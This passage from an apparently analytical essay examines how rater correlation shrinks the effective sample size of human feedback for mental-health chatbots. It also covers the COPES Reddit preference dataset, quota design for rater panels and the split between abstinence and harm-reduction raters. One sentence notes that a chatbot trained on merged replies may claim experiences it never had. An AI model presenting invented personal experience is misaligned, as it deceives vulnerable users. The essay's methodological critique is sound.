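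If the raters choose the warm reply 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the fifty raters and 19 for the five, compared with about 1 for 10,000 independent labels. The result from five raters therefore leaves it unclear whether most people with similar experience prefer the warm reply.

More labels from the same five people would barely help. A rater's labels are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is five here, however many the rater gives. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to language models. On one test, ten repeated judgments from a model were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so a developer can't replace missing people by asking an automated judge the same question repeatedly.

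The answer depends heavily on ρ. Killip and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.02 as the usual range in human studies, so 0.2 needs some justification. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) provides some from a very different task. Three Bangla speakers rated, on a five-point scale, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. Their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Differences in generosity between raters made up 29% of the random variation, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29.

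When a rater chooses between two replies, any tendency to score generously cancels out, but a preference for one model's style does not. A rough calculation from the emoji figures gives a ρ of a little under 0.1 for such comparisons. The table shows the effective number of labels, out of 10,000, for three values of ρ.

| Raters | Labels each | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 244 | 50 | 25 |
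| 50 | 200 | 2,008 | 478 | 245 |
| 500 | 20 | 7,246 | 3,448 | 2,083 |

Differences in personal taste were enough to make the emoji rankings unreliable. Leaving out one rater changed the top model in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first place to last. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a ranking would need 27 raters to be reliable by the conventional standard, and that with only three raters, adding more sentences would never make it reliable. The eight models were close in quality, so a task where the models differ more might need fewer raters.

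Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used material closer to crisis conversations, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that each of 123 people had rated for safety. They simulated comparisons between a model and a copy with some of its responses randomly changed. They found that ignoring that the same people had rated many conversations made the results look more certain than they were, and they recommend using more raters for each item.

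The formula assumes that every rater gives the same number of labels, that any two labels from one rater are equally correlated, and that raters are independent of one another. Raters from a single peer-run organisation may share its outlook, which would lower the true effective number. The formula also treats the panel as a random sample of the people whose views the developer wants, so it doesn't account for those who never join.

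The effective number also applies only to estimating an average, such as how often people with this history prefer warmth to a list. A reward model also learns which messages call for which kind of reply, and it may learn a lot about that from one person's 2,000 labels. For some purposes, then, the labels are worth more than 25 independent labels, but five people are still a weak basis for a claim about what people in recovery want.

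### Reddit replies instead of a panel

A developer could hear from far more people by using what they have already written. In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, COPES, from peer replies on Reddit. It contains 4,455 posts from 2011 to 2021 in which people sought support, drawn from a list of 55 mental health communities. The list covers subjects including trauma, bereavement and suicidal thoughts, but has no community for addiction. Each post needed at least three comments, so the researchers started with more than 13,000 comments.

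GPT-4.1 merged the comments on each post into one preferred reply, usually of 200 to 300 words. The researchers told it to focus on "good and actionable ideas", especially from people sharing their own experience, and not to invent advice. GPT-4.1 also wrote a deliberately unhelpful reply to each post, for example one that moralised or played down the problem. The researchers first trained three small language models to imitate the preferred replies, then trained them to favour those replies over the unhelpful ones.

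The main measure of success was "strategy alignment". A language model split each new reply into pieces of advice, and a program checked whether each piece closely resembled advice in the preferred replies to similar posts. A score of 1 would mean that every piece had a match. Even after both stages of training, about half of the advice had no match. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 0.32 to 0.50, Qwen 3-4B from 0.30 to 0.48, and MediPhi, a medical model, only from 0.46 to 0.47.

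Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. Training on the unhelpful replies added almost nothing, perhaps because the models already avoided the obvious mistakes in them. The gains over each model's original score also varied greatly between communities.

| Communities | Gemma | Qwen | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma and abuse | +103% | +20% | +20% |
| Psychosis and anxiety | +77% | +64% | +20% |
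| Compulsive disorders | +11% | +398% | −17% |
| Coping and therapy | +43% | +99% | +10% |
| Mood disorders | +44% | +51% | −8% |

A score that can't exceed 1 must have started at about 0.2 or lower to rise by 398%, so the increase is less impressive than it looks. The mood disorders group includes the forum SuicideWatch, where mistakes could be especially serious, and the medical model got slightly worse there.

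Training also shifted Gemma and Qwen from advice on self-soothing and reframing the problem toward problem-focused advice, meaning practical steps to change the situation. For trauma, however, all three models most often gave emotion-focused advice. The study had asked for actionable ideas, and its score counted only advice that contained an action, so the shift doesn't show that people on Reddit wanted more practical help. The researchers acknowledge that the score can miss support given through personal stories or validation.

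### What upvotes and merging leave out

The researchers kept only comments with a net score of at least 1, using the score as a weak sign of community approval. A new Reddit comment starts at 1, so this mainly removes comments that other users voted down. They also dropped comments that Reddit had flagged as controversial, which are often the ones people with lived experience disagree about. Votes don't show whether the voters had been through the problem or whether the person who asked found the comment helpful. Posts that attracted few comments are missing, and Chandra and colleagues cite research in which almost 35% of posts in health communities got no answer.

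Merging several people's comments into one reply loses more. Suppose three people answer the woman who drank after eleven months. One writes "I drank at eleven months too", another tells her to pour the rest away, and a third warns that a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can be in danger. A merged reply might drop the first comment because it contains no advice, and would have to choose between the other two or blend them. Nobody who trained a model on the merged reply could tell that the commenters had disagreed.

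The instructions also let GPT-4.1 present a commenter's experience with phrases such as "I've found that". A reply can then present several strangers' experiences as those of one person who never existed, and a chatbot trained on such replies may claim experiences it has not had.

Still, a forum archive can include people whom a panel can't. Many wrote while they were in distress, and some may have died since or never recovered. But COPES does not track what happened to them, so a developer couldn't compare the advice that survivors valued with the advice given to people who died. The researchers also did all the human checks themselves, and no outside person with lived experience judged the trained models' replies.

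### More raters and better quotas

Developers could limit the number of labels per person and hire more people. This would also spare raters long exposure to distressing messages, since at the pace of the doctors who checked SIM-VAIL's scores, 2,000 labels would take about 44 hours and 20 labels less than half an hour. But screening, briefing and supporting 500 people would cost more than doing so for five, and it may not be possible to find 500 people with a rare experience.

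*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends having raters label the same items, repeat some of their judgments and provide details about themselves. A developer that did this could estimate ρ from its own data instead of assuming 0.2.

Hiring more people through the same channels would leave the same groups out, so developers also need quotas. The Parkinson's case is a good reason to base quotas on experience as well as age, gender and ethnicity. *Learning as an outcome of involvement in research* also recommends looking for diverse experiences of the topic. For addiction, a developer might reserve places for people with current, recent and distant experience, and for people who recovered with medication, through a mutual-aid group or on their own.

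Combining four conditions, three levels of recency and three routes to recovery gives 36 groups, so a panel of fifty would have only one or two people in most of them. It makes more sense to set quotas only for differences that change the ratings, which a small pilot could identify. Staley and colleagues add that people with experience of the topic can help decide whose experience is relevant.

Needle exchanges and homeless shelters might help recruit people who avoid clinics and would never see an advertisement for raters. A developer could ask bereaved relatives what had helped the person who died and what had made things worse. Staley and colleagues warn against treating carers as proxies for patients but accept that it may sometimes be necessary.

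### Abstinence and harm reduction

Even a well-balanced panel will disagree about some replies. On addiction, for example, supporters of abstinence want people to stop completely, while supporters of harm reduction try to make use less dangerous for people who can't or won't stop. Suppose a user writes that she is going to drink tonight, and ten raters score three replies from 0 to 10. Six of the raters favour abstinence and four favour harm reduction.

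| Reply | Abstinence raters | Harm-reduction raters | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her not to drink | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Explains how to drink less dangerously | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Asks what she wants from tonight and offers help with either | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The reply that urges her not to drink has the higher average score. If four raters had favoured abstinence and six harm reduction, the advice on safer drinking would have won with an average of 6.2. Reinforcement learning can then make the narrow winner the chatbot's usual answer, so the choice of two raters could decide what a very large number of users are told.

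A developer could instead keep a separate score for each group and look for replies that neither group rejects, which here would favour the question. Jury learning would also keep the groups' views separate. This would still be necessary if the developer hired clinicians, since psychiatrists also disagree about what a good reply is. Keeping the full spread of ratings can also save money. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, three measures that used the full spread could distinguish the two models with 1,000 ratings, while accuracy based on the most common label needed 5,000.

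Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether methadone saves lives, and a developer shouldn't preserve those as if they were differences in values. A reply that tells someone to give up methadone because it isn't "real sobriety" is dangerous however many raters like it. When both replies are reasonably safe, the user's goal is a better guide than the size of either group. A woman who has relapsed after eleven months sober probably wants help to stop again, while someone who has never tried to stop may only want to get through the night safely.
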